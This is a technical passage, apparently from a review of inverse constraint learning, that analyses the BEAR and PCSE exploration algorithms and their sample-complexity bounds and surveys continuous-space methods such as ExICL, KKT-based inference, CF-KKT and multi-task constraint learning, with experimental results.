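Under a hard constraint, the criterion is nearly all or nothing. The minimal set contains every way of assigning positive costs, up to $C_{\max}$, to the forbidden pairs. If the learner identifies these pairs correctly, its set equals the true one and the error is zero. If it omits the short action, the error is $C_{\max}$, because the true set includes a cost function that gives the action the maximum cost, while every cost function in the estimated set gives it zero. An extra pair causes an error of the same size in the other direction. So for any target error below $C_{\max}$, the learner must get the sign of every reward advantage right.

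Exact ties make this impossible for a learner that relies only on the signs of its estimated advantages. If an action the expert doesn't take has exactly the same value as the expert's choice, its true advantage is zero. Where moves are random, the estimate will almost always be slightly above or below zero, however many samples the learner collects. When the estimate is above zero, the learner forbids a harmless action. The preprint's proof doesn't cover this case because $A_{\min}$ leaves out advantages of zero. A learner could solve the problem by forbidding an action only if its estimated advantage exceeds the margin of error.

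Both lines of the criterion use the source environment's transition probabilities, so the guarantee only partly carries over to other environments. A single cost is the difference between $Q$ at one step and the discounted $Q$ at the next. If the $Q$-values of an estimated cost are within $\eta$ of those of the true cost for all state-action pairs, each single cost is off by at most $(1+\gamma)\eta$. In a target environment with the same states and actions, the total could be off by up to $(1+\gamma)\eta/(1-\gamma)$. For a discount factor of 0.9, this is $19\eta$, so an accuracy of 0.05 in the source could become an error of 0.95 in the target.

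### BEAR

Bounded Error Aggregate Reduction (BEAR) uses the learner's uncertainty as a reward. It repeats the following steps:

1. Give every state-action pair a reward equal to its current uncertainty $U_k(s,a)$, in place of the task's own reward.
2. Find a policy that collects as much of this reward as possible, with any standard reinforcement learning method.
3. Follow that policy for a fixed number of episodes, recording each next state and asking for the expert's action in each state visited.
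4. Update the estimated transitions, the estimated expert policy and the uncertainties.
5. Stop if the largest uncertainty, divided by $1-\gamma$, is no greater than $\eta$.

BEAR plans several moves ahead when it computes the policy in step 2, so it can lead the learner through familiar cells to a distant corner that the learner has hardly visited. As the learner collects samples there, the uncertainty falls and the next policy leads somewhere else. A learner that picked the least-tried action in its current cell would explore locally instead.

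In step 4, the preprint's formulas for the expert's policy and the transitions use the same counts, which record the learner's own actions. To estimate the expert's policy, the learner has to count the expert's answers separately.

With the theoretical value of $\sigma$, every pair's uncertainty stays at $C_{\max}$ until that pair has 400 million samples. Until some pair reaches that number, every policy collects the same reward, so the uncertainties cannot guide BEAR's exploration. A practical implementation needs a much smaller constant.

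### PCSE

BEAR explores everywhere, including regions that no good policy would enter. Policy-Constrained Strategic Exploration (PCSE) follows the same loop but searches for the exploration policy only among candidates that pass two tests for whether they could still be optimal.

The cost test uses the learner's current estimate of the cost. A candidate policy's expected cost may exceed the lowest achievable cost by at most $4\eta_k+\epsilon$, where $\eta_k$ is the accuracy reached so far and $\epsilon$ is the budget. The preprint's appendix has $4\eta_k+2\epsilon$ instead, which makes no difference when the budget is zero. As the estimates improve, $4\eta_k$ shrinks and the test excludes more policies.

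The reward test keeps policies that earn enough reward compared with the best safe policy under the current estimates. Yue and colleagues reason that policies with higher rewards lead to places that may be constrained, because only a constraint could have kept the expert from following those policies.

PCSE chooses the candidate policy that collects the most uncertainty. Expected reward, expected cost and collected uncertainty are all linear in the occupancy measure $\rho$, so this choice is a linear program with one inequality for each test. The algorithm puts a penalty on violating each inequality and alternately updates the penalties and $\rho$, at different speeds, until they converge. It then recovers the policy by dividing $\rho(s,a)$ by the sum of $\rho$ over all actions in that state. Exploration stops once no candidate can collect more uncertainty than the target accuracy allows.

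The preprint proves that the true optimal policy always passes the cost test. Its proof for the reward test doesn't establish the same thing. The test requires a candidate to beat the estimated best safe policy by a margin of

$$\frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\big\|P-\hat P\big\|_\infty+\frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\big\|\pi^*-\hat\pi^*\big\|_\infty ,$$

and the proof shows that any policy that does so is at least as good as the true optimum. It does not show that the optimum itself does so. With a discount factor of 0.9, the margin is at least 180 times the error in the transitions. No policy can earn more than 10, so an error of 0.06 would leave no candidates at all. If the margin had a minus sign, allowing candidates to fall short of the estimated best by that amount, the same inequalities would prove that the optimal policy passes. The learner would still need an upper limit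 for the margin, since it can't measure its own errors.

### How many samples the guarantees require

If BEAR stops with accuracy $\eta$, the preprint's theorem limits the number of samples, leaving out logarithmic factors, to

$$n\le\tilde O\Big(\frac{\sigma^2SA}{(1-\gamma)^2\eta^2}\Big),$$

where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions. The factor $SA$ is there because the learner has to sample every pair. Halving $\eta$ quadruples the count, as usual for averages. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ reflects the way errors in single costs add up over time. Since $\sigma$ also contains $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, the count grows with the sixth power of $1/(1-\gamma)$. Raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by more than a million if nothing else changes.

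The bound grows fastest in practice when breaking the constraint would have gained the expert very little. The table gives the value of the expression for 392 state-action pairs, a discount factor of 0.9 and a target accuracy of 1, which is a tenth of the largest possible total cost.

| Smallest advantage | $\sigma$ | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 399 | 6 billion |
| 0.09 | 3,909 | 600 billion |
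| 0.009 | 39,009 | 60 trillion |

Distance from the reward has the same effect. If both routes in the example were ten steps longer, discounting would shrink the advantage of the short action from 0.09 to 0.031, and the learner would need about eight times as many samples to infer the same constraint.

For PCSE, the limit is the smaller of two expressions:

$$n\le\tilde O\Big(\min\Big\{\frac{\sigma^2SA}{(1-\gamma)^2\eta_K^2},\;\frac{\sigma^2(6\eta_{K-1}+\epsilon)^2SA}{(A^c_{\min})^2\,\eta_K^2}\Big\}\Big).$$

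The left expression is BEAR's, so the bound for PCSE is never worse. In the right expression, $\eta_K$ and $\eta_{K-1}$ are the accuracies after the last iteration and the one before, and $A^c_{\min}$ is the smallest cost advantage. The minimum must exclude actions with zero cost advantage, because every state has at least one and the expression would otherwise be infinite. A larger cost gap or a smaller budget makes the constraint easier to infer. If the learner collects very many samples in each iteration, $\eta_{K-1}$ is much larger than $\eta_K$ and the benefit disappears.

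Under a hard constraint, the right-hand expression can be far smaller. If the last two iterations have about the same accuracy and the cost gap is 1, the accuracies cancel, leaving $36\,\sigma^2SA$ however strict the target is. For a target of 0.1, BEAR's expression is $10{,}000\,\sigma^2SA$, about 280 times as large. This fits the fact that hard constraints are all-or-nothing, so a learner that has the right list gains nothing from further precision.

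These are upper bounds on the number of samples needed, so a learner may need far fewer. In the two-route example every move succeeds, and a learner that knew this could work out everything after trying each action once and asking the expert one question in each cell. With a target accuracy of 1, the bound allows for about 1.5 billion samples of each state-action pair, because it has to cover every environment with the same constants, including very random ones. Comparing upper bounds therefore can't show which algorithm is faster. The preprint proves essentially the same rate as BEAR's for a learner that samples every state-action pair equally often. But that learner needs a generative model, a simulator that it can place in any state, while BEAR has to travel from the initial state.

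The proof for BEAR does not fully account for this travel. It adds up the samples that each pair needs, as if the learner could collect exactly that many from each. Suppose a learner reaches some cell in only one episode out of 10,000, whatever policy it follows. BEAR's stopping rule requires as many samples there as anywhere else, and the learner would need about 10,000 episodes to collect each one. In a grid with 392 pairs, this would exceed the theorem's total. BEAR would never stop if the learner could not reach the cell at all.

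The uncertainty of a pair also depends only on how often the learner has tried that pair. But the reward advantage of an action depends on everything that follows it, so the estimated advantage of a well-tried action can be badly wrong if the learner knows little about the next cell. BEAR's stopping rule avoids this problem by taking the largest uncertainty over all pairs. PCSE's rule adds up the uncertainties along a policy's path, so it needs a further argument.

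Another difficulty is that the learner computes its value estimates from the same samples it uses to estimate the transitions, whereas Hoeffding's inequality assumes the values are fixed beforehand. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Li and Yang (2026) describe separating the value estimates from the transition estimates as one of the biggest challenges in analysing such algorithms. Earlier proofs for constrained problems achieved this separation only with bounds that grew with the square of the number of states.

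Liu and colleagues study the forward problem, in which the learner knows the cost function and needs a good policy. They prove that if small constraint violations are acceptable, a learner that must move through the environment to collect data needs about $SAH^3/\eta^2$ episodes of $H$ steps, which matches the lower bound for unconstrained problems. In their setting, state-action pairs that are hard to reach have little effect on the learner's expected reward or cost. The result does not carry over directly to feasible cost sets because the criterion for those sets weights all state-action pairs equally.

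### Lower bounds

A lower bound would show how many samples every algorithm needs in the worst case. Yue and colleagues left this for future work, and no one appears to have published such a bound for feasible cost sets since.

Research on rewards has gone further. According to *Reward Compatibility* (2025), researchers proved the first lower bound on the number of samples needed to estimate the feasible reward set with a generative model, and the US-IRL algorithm matches it. Lazzati and colleagues proved that the number of expert samples must grow at least in proportion to the number of states, even if the expert is deterministic and the learner can query any state. This requirement doesn't apply if the learner already knows the expert's policy.

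A similar minimum should apply to costs. Until the learner has seen what the expert does in a state, it can't tell which action there must have zero cost. A seven-by-seven grid therefore requires about 49 answers from a deterministic expert. This is far below the upper bound, and the true requirement could lie anywhere between the two.

Lazzati and colleagues also studied the easier task of judging how compatible a given reward is with the expert. They proved a lower bound of order $\frac{H^3SA}{\eta^2}\big(S+\log\frac1\delta\big)$ episodes and gave an algorithm that matches it. In large problems this bound grows with $S^2A$, whereas the upper bound for costs grows only with $SA$. The results don't contradict each other, because the tasks differ. The extra factor of $S$ probably comes from having to be accurate for every possible reward at once. This isn't required under hard constraints,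 since the learner knows the reward and $V^c$ is zero. Under a soft constraint, $V^c$ varies across the set, so the same factor may be necessary.

### Experiments

Yue and colleagues compared six exploration strategies on their four gridworlds, where 5% of moves fail. Alongside BEAR and PCSE, they ran four rivals:

- random exploration;
- an $\epsilon$-greedy strategy, which acts at random with a probability that falls as $1/\sqrt{k}$ (this $\epsilon$ has nothing to do with the budget);
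- a maximum-entropy strategy, which favours actions the learner has rarely chosen;
- an upper-confidence-bound strategy, which picks the action with the highest optimistic estimate.

Each iteration was one episode of up to 50 steps. The researchers repeated every run with five random seeds and tracked the learned policy's discounted reward and cost, as well as the weighted overlap between the inferred and true constraints.

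PCSE needed the fewest samples, though all six strategies, including random exploration, eventually reached similar performance. In a summary of the published version, Yue and colleagues write that PCSE outperformed six baselines.

The results support PCSE as a faster way to explore small grids. They are weaker evidence about large environments, because random movement soon covers a 49-cell grid and leaves little room for planned exploration to do better. The experiments also don't test the sample counts in the theorems. With the constants used earlier, collecting 400 million samples of each state-action pair would take more than three billion episodes of 50 steps.

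The researchers also tested PCSE in Point Maze, a continuous environment. A ball moves through a maze five metres wide by pushing itself in one of eight directions. Its state consists of its position and velocity, with random noise on the position. It receives a reward of 1 for coming within half a metre of the goal and incurs a cost of 1 in a forbidden cell one metre from the centre. The ball never returns to exactly the same state, so the learner can't count visits directly. It estimated the counts from a fitted model of how densely it had visited each region. PCSE inferred constraint locations in the maze, and the researchers report the reward and cost during training. The theorems cover only finite numbers of states and actions, so their guarantees don't apply to this experiment.

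### Asking the expert

Both algorithms require an expert who can answer questions in whatever state the learner reaches, and a fixed set of demonstrations can't replace those answers. If all the demonstrations begin at the start cell of the two-route example, none shows what the expert would do in cell $x$, so the learner can't compute the reward advantage of the short action. In their work on rewards, Lazzati and colleagues assume a fixed set of demonstrations and let the learner explore only the transitions, on the grounds that most applications work this way.

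The learner can ask the expert fewer questions than it collects samples. It needs to ask a deterministic expert only once in each state, but it has to ask a stochastic expert repeatedly to estimate how often the expert chooses each action.

The expert's answers can also contain information that the algorithms don't use. For example, if the learner asked about cell $x$ and the expert could reply that nothing there was safe, the learner could distinguish gas in the cell from a rotten plank on the way to it.

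### Exploring under an unknown constraint

While exploring, the learner can break the constraint it is trying to infer. Under a hard constraint, any action the expert never takes might be forbidden, and the learner has to take such an action to learn from experience where it leads. Repeating the expert's actions is safe but gives no information about the others. Exploration can therefore be safe only if the learner has another source of information, such as a simulator, earlier records or a reliable map.

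Even under a soft constraint, a learner that follows the expert and only rarely tries other actions could exceed the cost budget. This is because a deterministic expert already uses the whole budget if any action it does not take has a positive reward advantage. The learner would not detect the violation, because it receives no signal when it incurs a cost.

BEAR ignores costs. Under its guarantee, a learner in the two-route example would cross the rotten plank as often as needed to reduce its uncertainty about that action. PCSE adds the cost test, which Yue and colleagues describe as a way to stay resilient to estimation errors. The test limits exploration least at the start, when the learner has the least information. At that point $\eta_0$ is $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 10 for a discount factor of 0.9, so the test allows an extra cost of 40. Every policy passes, because the largest possible total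 cost is 10. Under a hard constraint, the test excludes a policy with an estimated cost of 1 only after $\eta_k$ has fallen below 0.25.

The test also depends on the size of the estimated cost, which is arbitrary under a hard constraint. A learner that assigned the short action a cost of 0.01 would keep allowing it until $\eta_k$ fell below 0.0025. The reward test works against this one. Any policy that earns more than the expert must break the constraint, and PCSE explores high-reward policies because they lead to where the constraints are.

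The experiments do not measure this risk. They report the costs of the learned policy but not those the learner incurred while exploring. Constraint violations are harmless in a simulated grid.

Avoiding constraint violations during learning is difficult even when the learner knows the cost of each action. Liu and colleagues note that it often requires additional assumptions, such as a known safe action in every state or a known safe policy together with its true cost. An ICRL learner that can query the expert has the safe policy, but it doesn't know that policy's cost under a soft constraint, or how much cost any departure from the policy would add.

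## Finding feasible constraints in continuous problems and with more demonstrations

The formulas for the feasible cost set need a separate entry for every state-action pair, which is practical only for small problems such as the 49-cell grids. A robot arm with seven joints has infinitely many possible positions. Methods for continuous problems replace the set with something a computer can store, such as a few example constraints, a list of regions that every consistent constraint forbids, or a single best guess. Most of them also learn from recorded demonstrations, whereas BEAR and PCSE have the learner explore.

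### Collecting several feasible constraints

In *Toward Exploratory Inverse Constraint Inference with Generative Diffusion Verifiers*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) search for several neural networks that each explain the expert's behavior. Their method, exploratory inverse constraint learning (ExICL), needs the reward, the expert's trajectories and a second set of trajectories from agents that may have been unsafe.

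To avoid training a new policy for every candidate constraint, ExICL uses a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to turn random noise into realistic data in many small steps. Here the data are whole trajectories, and the researchers train the model once on all the recordings. To check a candidate cost function $c$, they steer each step toward trajectories with a high value of

$$\sum_t\big[r(s_t,a_t)-\lambda\,c(s_t,a_t)\big],$$

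where $\lambda$ is the price of cost from the Lagrangian form. If the candidate is right, the generated trajectory should match one of the expert's. If it doesn't, the algorithm raises the cost of what the generated trajectory did, lowers the cost of what the expert did and tries again.

Once a candidate passes, the algorithm stores it and looks for another. An extra term in the training objective now favors cost functions that differ from the stored ones and permit most state-action pairs. The search repeats with different weights on this term, so the collection ranges from strict constraints to lenient ones. A user who knows the application can then choose among them.

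In three simulated mazes, agents that used an ExICL constraint earned the full reward of 1 with an average cost of at most 0.01. ICSDICE, an earlier method that also learns a constraint from fixed recordings, had average costs of 0.02, 1.20 and 0.14. On a simulated two-legged runner that was not allowed to move backward, ExICL collected a reward of 5,298 before any violation, compared with 2,315 for ICSDICE. The two methods were about equal on a four-legged robot with limited joint speeds. In the mazes, Zhao and colleagues used only the learned constraint with the largest weight, so these scores show that one stored constraint works well but don't show whether the collection is complete.

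To test diversity, the researchers compared the costs that different stored constraints assigned to the same trajectories. For trajectories that broke the true constraint, costs varied more across the stored constraints than across networks made by adding random noise to a learned network or restarting training from random weights. But the budget was close to zero, so differences in the size of a positive cost meant little. The robots' behavior is better evidence of diversity. For example, the two-legged runner moved different distances under different stored constraints.

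The collection is not guaranteed to include the true constraint. The check also depends on the recordings, because the diffusion model seldom generates a route that does not appear in them. If no recording in the two-route example showed the short route, the model would still produce the long route under a cost function that permitted everything, so that cost function could pass.

### Regions that every consistent constraint forbids

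A few examples can reveal that feasible constraints disagree about a state, but they can't prove that all feasible constraints agree. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, obtain such proofs by dividing the space into cells. Let $O(z)$ be 1 if cell $z$ is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. Every demonstration $\xi^E$ and every better trajectory $\xi'$ that the expert declined then adds a condition:

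$$\sum_{z\in\xi^E}O(z)=0,\qquad\sum_{z\in\xi'}O(z)\ge 1 .$$

Here "better" means a higher reward. In the robotics papers, this is a lower cost, where cost is a quantity the expert minimizes, such as path length.

An integer program, which searches over whole-number values, finds an unsafe region that meets all the conditions. To test whether every consistent region includes a particular cell, the solver searches for a solution in which that cell is safe. If there is none, the cell must be unsafe. Testing all $G$ cells takes at most $G$ runs, although there are $2^G$ possible regions.

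The method needs the reward and the dynamics to find the declined trajectories. It starts from a trajectory that beats the demonstration, changes it by a random amount in a random direction, keeps the result if it still beats the demonstration and is physically possible, and repeats. A long trajectory is weak evidence because the danger could be anywhere along it, so the method also changes only short pieces of a demonstration. If changing only one state improves a trajectory, the new state must be unsafe.

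They illustrated the value of declined trajectories on a five-by-five grid with a U-shaped unsafe region. Before any demonstration, about 34 million regions were possible.

| Demonstrations | Regions consistent with the demonstrations alone | Regions also consistent with the declined trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

The last three regions differ only in two cells. At least one of these cells must be unsafe, but no task on the grid has a shorter path through just one of them, so more demonstrations can't show which are unsafe.

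In the two-route example, this method would mark cell $x$ as unsafe, because it is the only cell on the short route that the expert doesn't visit. The proof that guarantees this result assumes that the danger lies in a cell, so the result is wrong if the real danger is the rotten plank. The method can also define constraints on other features, including actions, but someone has to choose those features in advance.

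As before, even unlimited demonstrations cannot identify the inner part of a thick obstacle, because any path that reaches it also crosses the outer part. Chou and colleagues prove that if the agent moves at most a distance $\Delta x$ per step, the method can establish that a state is unsafe only if it lies within $\Delta x$ of the unsafe region's boundary. The reward also limits what the learner can infer. When the expert minimizes path length, no alternative is shorter than a straight path, so the learner can infer nothing about a wall from a demonstration that runs straight along it.

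Inferring constraints from imperfect experts requires a margin. In a test with people steering a simulated car, the researchers treated an alternative path as certainly unsafe only if its cost was more than 10% below that of the driver's path. For smaller reductions, they lowered the probability in proportion, so a 5% reduction gave a 50% chance that the alternative was unsafe.

### Using the conditions for a local optimum

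Sampling better trajectories becomes difficult for robots with many joints, and few people find the best possible trajectory for a whole task. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) avoids both problems by using the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which hold, under mild assumptions, for any trajectory that small changes can't improve.

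Suppose a function $g(x,\theta)$ is positive at unsafe states and zero or negative at safe ones, with unknown parameters $\theta$ such as the edges of a box. For the total reward $R$ of a demonstration, the conditions require

$$\nabla R=\lambda\nabla g+(\text{terms for the dynamics and known limits}),\qquad \lambda\ge 0,\qquad \lambda g=0 .$$

If moving in some direction would increase the reward, a constraint must block that direction. The multiplier $\lambda$ measures how strongly the unknown constraint blocks it, and is zero unless the expert is on the constraint's boundary.

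The values of $\theta$ that satisfy these conditions for every demonstration form a set $\mathcal F$, which replaces the feasible cost set. A state is guaranteed safe if it is safe for every $\theta$ in $\mathcal F$, and guaranteed unsafe if it is unsafe for every $\theta$ in $\mathcal F$. As in the grid method, the solver tests whether a state is guaranteed safe by assuming it is unsafe and checking whether any solution remains, and vice versa. If solutions exist under both assumptions, the state is undecided.

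The guarantee holds because the true $\theta$ satisfies the conditions and so belongs to $\mathcal F$, which means that anything that holds for every member of $\mathcal F$ also holds for the true constraint. This requires the right form for $g$ and demonstrations that are locally optimal. If the obstacle is curved but the learner assumes a single box, the true constraint isn't in $\mathcal F$ and the guarantee fails.

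Assuming only that the expert's path is locally optimal can leave more constraints feasible. An infinitely thin wall touching the expert's path is enough to explain why small changes to the path don't improve it. A much shorter path that the expert declined could show that the obstacle has some thickness. But in their robot experiments, Chou and colleagues learned more from the KKT conditions than from sampling, because sampling found too few useful alternatives.

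The method can also treat the reward's weights as unknown and certify only states that are safe for every allowed reward. The range of behavior these rewards can explain matters more than the number of weights. In one test with two weights that could be negative, the method could not classify any state, because the expert might have wanted the longest path, which would explain the detour without an obstacle. With twenty weights that all had to be positive, the method still recovered the whole constraint.

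For a seven-joint arm serving drinks, the researchers used five human demonstrations to infer 15 parameters, including how far the arm had to stay from the customer. The computation took 17.2 seconds and recovered the full safe and unsafe sets, although the demonstrations were imperfect and the guarantee didn't strictly apply. For a simulated quadrotor, they inferred 23 parameters from six demonstrations in 19.4 seconds. Checking one state took an average of 16.4 seconds for the arm and 26.6 for the quadrotor.

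### Learning the dynamics from safe demonstrations

The KKT method needs the equations of the robot's dynamics, and ICSDICE and ExICL need recordings that may include unsafe behavior. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) introduces Counterfactual KKT (CF-KKT), which needs neither. CF-KKT returns a single neural network for $g$, so it doesn't describe the range of feasible constraints.

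CF-KKT first trains another network to predict the next state from the expert's transitions. It then takes a stretch of 24 steps from a demonstration, adds random noise to the expert's controls and uses the learned dynamics to simulate what would have happened. It repeats this 64 times for each stretch and scores every simulation by

$$\hat J=\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^h r(x_h,u_h)+\gamma^H\hat V(x_H),$$

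where $x_h$ and $u_h$ are the simulated states and controls, $H$ is 24 and $\hat V$ estimates the reward still to come. Without $\hat V$, a simulation could score well by rushing into a dead end. CF-KKT scores the expert's own controls in the same learned model and keeps only the simulations that beat them.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a better simulation must break the constraint at some step if the expert is globally optimal, the dynamics are exact and $\hat V$ is the highest reward a safe continuation could earn. Otherwise an agent could follow the simulation, continue safely and beat the expert. In practice, they fit $\hat V$ to the rewards the expert later collected, so it may be wrong in states the expert never reached.

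Training the constraint network combines two losses. The counterfactual loss raises the average value of $g$ along the selected simulations. The KKT loss, which uses only the demonstrations, penalizes violations of the KKT conditions and positive values of $g$ on the expert's path, and keeps $g$ close to zero there. The researchers apply a simplified form of the conditions to one transition at a time. When they tried the full conditions, which link neighboring steps, training failed on two of the robots and reward collapsed in the other environments.

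Each loss fails on its own. With the counterfactual loss alone, the network classified every test transition as unsafe in all five simulated robot tasks. With the KKT loss alone, it classified too many as safe in four of them. For a four-legged robot with a speed limit, it classified 99% as safe when only 77% were. Using both losses brought the share classified as safe closer to the true share on average, but it was still too low in all five tasks. For a one-legged hopping robot, it was 24% when the true share was 45%.

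### Results and errors in the learned dynamics

In four simulated mazes, the researchers measured overlap by dividing the area marked unsafe on both the true and learned maps by the area marked unsafe on either. CF-KKT averaged 0.707 and ICSDICE 0.425. For both methods, the researchers marked the 15% of positions with the highest scores as unsafe, so the overlap reflects how well a method ranks positions rather than how well it chooses a cutoff. Planning with CF-KKT's learned maps reduced the share of time spent in unsafe areas in every maze, in one case from 17.4% to 4.2%.

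The robot tasks gave the following average numbers of unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000.

| Robot | Limited quantity | ICSDICE | CF-KKT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged | Forward speed | 87.5 | 2.8 |
| Four-legged | Joint speeds | 82.3 | 15.3 |
| One-legged hopper | Foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 |
| Two-legged runner | Position | 83.0 | 54.3 |
| Two-legged walker | Forward speed | 170.1 | 74.3 |

These are reductions of 35% to 97%. CF-KKT learned each constraint from about 50,000 expert transitions, while ICSDICE also had 200,000 transitions from suboptimal policies. However, for both methods, the researchers then removed the suboptimal transitions that the learned constraint marked as unsafe and used the rest to train the final policies. The experiment therefore shows that CF-KKT can learn a constraint from safe data, but not that safe data is enough to train a safe robot.

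In every task, at least 92% of the selected simulations violated the true constraints. The share of individual states that were unsafe was lower, ranging from 75% to 100%. For the two-legged runner, no selected simulation was unsafe at its first step, but 83% were by the last. The counterfactual loss raises the average over the whole simulation, so it also pushes the safe early states toward being forbidden.

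These figures don't show how much the reward comparison contributes, because the researchers didn't report how often the rejected simulations broke the constraint. In the robot tasks, controls range from $-1$ to 1 and the noise had a standard deviation of 2, so more than 60% of the changed controls ended up at a limit. Such extreme controls may break many constraints whether or not they bring more reward. They also take the simulations far from the demonstrations used to learn the dynamics, where predictions are least reliable.

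The paper's theorem about errors in the dynamics covers a simpler version of the method, in which the learner knows the form of the constraint and solves for its parameters. Let $\psi$ be the weights of the dynamics network and $z$ the solution, which includes the constraint parameters. For a small change in the weights from $\hat\psi$ to $\psi$, the theorem says that

$$\|z(\psi)-z(\hat\psi)\|\le L\,\|\psi-\hat\psi\|+\text{second-order terms}.$$

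The factor $L$ depends on the problem and can be large, so a small modeling error could still move the constraint a long way. The theorem also assumes that the dynamics model is four times continuously differentiable. The networks in the experiments don't meet this assumption because they use rectified linear units, whose output has kinks.

Tests of this simpler version used one demonstration per robot. For a quadcopter, it recovered an obstacle's size exactly. For a swimming robot, it overestimated the radius by 10% (a squared radius of 0.0484 instead of 0.04). For a four-legged robot that had to keep its position above $-3$, it placed the boundary at $-2.05$, which forbids some safe positions. Zhang and colleagues link this error to demonstrations that fit the KKT conditions poorly. A version of ICSDICE that used the same constraint form placed the boundary at $-3.99$, which permits some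 unsafe ones.

The neural version has no such theorem. Simulations of 24 steps led to fewer violations than simulations of 12 or 48 steps in all five tasks. Short simulations can end before a change in the controls affects the constrained quantity, while prediction errors accumulate more in long ones.

CF-KKT also depends on the reward. When the researchers replaced the true reward with a network trained to predict its values, the average number of unsafe steps for the two-legged runner rose from 54 to 134. The average fell to 51 when they also trained the network to match the reward's gradient, which determines the direction the expert would like to move. But this training used the gradient of the true reward, so the test doesn't show that CF-KKT works when the reward is unknown.

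### Demonstrations of several tasks

A learner given demonstrations of only one task may learn the trivial constraint, which forbids everything the expert didn't visit. Kim, Swamy and colleagues explain why in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*. Many reinforcement learning methods encourage a policy to keep some randomness, so the learner has a small chance of visiting every reachable state. The trivial constraint is then the one that best distinguishes the learner from the expert.

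Their remedy is to learn one constraint from experts who have different rewards but face the same dynamics and dangers. For $K$ tasks, the algorithm alternates between two steps. It trains a policy $\pi^k$ for each task under the current constraint, and then chooses a new cost function $c$ that makes

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[J(\pi^k,c)-J(\pi_E^k,c)\big]$$

large, where $J(\pi,c)$ is the expected total cost of a policy and $\pi_E^k$ is the expert for task $k$. Every expert must satisfy the new constraint, so a state that one expert visits can't be forbidden in any task.

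A second task could resolve the ambiguity in the two-route example. Suppose another expert has to make a delivery to cell $x$ and enters it by a different door. This shows that the cell contains no gas, which leaves the rotten plank as the explanation for the original detour.

Kim and colleagues tested the idea in a maze with a simulated four-legged robot and ten tasks, each with its goal in a different cell of the rightmost column. The robot could pass through the walls but incurred a cost for doing so. A constraint learned from one task wrongly blocked seven of the ten goals. Averaging ten separately learned constraints still blocked six, and combining them so that a cell was forbidden if any one of them forbade it blocked all ten. A constraint learned from all the tasks together matched the true walls in every cell of a ten-by-ten map.

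Combining separately learned constraints failed because each one forbade cells that only the other experts visited. The researchers didn't test the opposite combination, which would forbid a cell only if all ten constraints forbade it. That would use each expert's visits to mark cells as allowed, but it would also remove a real wall if even one constraint had missed it.

The number of tasks needed depends on the goal. To identify a cost function exactly, up to scale, Kim and colleagues require as many distinct expert policies as there are state-action pairs, or 392 for the seven-by-seven grid. Each expert must also have some chance of visiting every reachable pair. Their proof allows negative costs that offset positive ones, but hard constraints have non-negative costs and a budget of zero. An expert who might visit every pair would break any such constraint, so the result doesn't cover them.

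They consider exact identification an unnecessarily strong goal, because a learner needs to know the constraint only where its tasks are likely to take it. If new tasks come from the same distribution as the old ones, a learner that has seen enough of them will be about as safe as the experts on average and earn about as much reward. The required number is

$$K\ge O\Big(\frac{(2T)^2}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{|\mathcal F_c|}{\delta}\Big),$$

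where $T$ is the length of a task, $\varepsilon$ the permitted error in estimating total cost, $|\mathcal F_c|$ the number of candidate constraints and $\delta$ the chance of failure. With an error of a tenth of $T$, 1,000 candidates and a 5% chance of failure, the inequality in the proof gives about 2,100 tasks. The maze needed only ten, but its goals all lay in one column. The guarantee is also an average, so it allows a new task to be dangerous if such tasks are rare.

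### Choosing which demonstrations to request

Demonstrations of whatever tasks happen to be available may give the same information repeatedly. In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025) let the learner choose where the next demonstration starts and ends. As with BEAR, the learner targets the places where it is most uncertain, but it asks an expert who knows the constraint for a demonstration there instead of exploring them itself.

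The learner represents its uncertainty about the constraint with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that gives a mean and a variance at every point. The KKT conditions identify points where a demonstration touches the constraint boundary, since the expert could have taken a shorter path without the constraint. They also give the direction the boundary faces at those points. The learner fits the Gaussian process to these points and uses it to estimate the constraint between them, assuming that the constraint varies smoothly.

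The algorithm then draws several plausible constraint functions from this distribution. It finds the point with the greatest variance on each function's boundary and chooses a start and a goal on either side, so that the expert's shortest path is likely to bend around the boundary near that point. The best placement depends on whether the boundary curves outward or inward, which is unknown, so the algorithm requests a demonstration for each case. It adds the new demonstrations to its data and repeats the process.

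Qiu and colleagues compared this with choosing starts and goals at random. The table shows how often the learned constraint correctly classified randomly chosen points as safe or unsafe.

| Simulated system | Chosen demonstrations | Random demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, obstacle 1 | 99.96% | 97.88% |
| Unicycle, obstacle 2 | 100% | 99.12% |
| Unicycle, obstacle 3 | 99.56% | 94.92% |
| Quadcopter | 99.19% | 94.23% |

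The differences look small because most points lie far from a boundary and are easy to classify. For the quadcopter, choosing the demonstrations reduced the error rate from 5.8% to 0.8%. The method also made fewer errors on a real seven-joint arm, although the researchers gave no accuracy figure because a seven-dimensional space is hard to sample.

The most informative requests are also the riskiest, because they place the expert near a boundary the learner doesn't yet know. Qiu and colleagues required most starts and goals to have an estimated 55% chance of being safe, but required only 30% for some starts. A simulator can discard an impossible request, but a person working with a real robot would need to check each one before beginning.

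## Planning to satisfy every feasible constraint

A learner that keeps the whole feasible cost set must still choose one policy for the target environment. The cautious choice is the robust plan, which maximizes reward while staying within budget under every cost function in the set.

Let $\tilde P$, $\tilde r$ and $\tilde\mu_0$ be the target's transition probabilities, reward and initial distribution, and let $\mathcal C$ be the feasible cost set. The robust plan is the occupancy measure $\rho\ge 0$ that solves

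$$\max_{\rho}\;\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,\tilde r(s,a)$$

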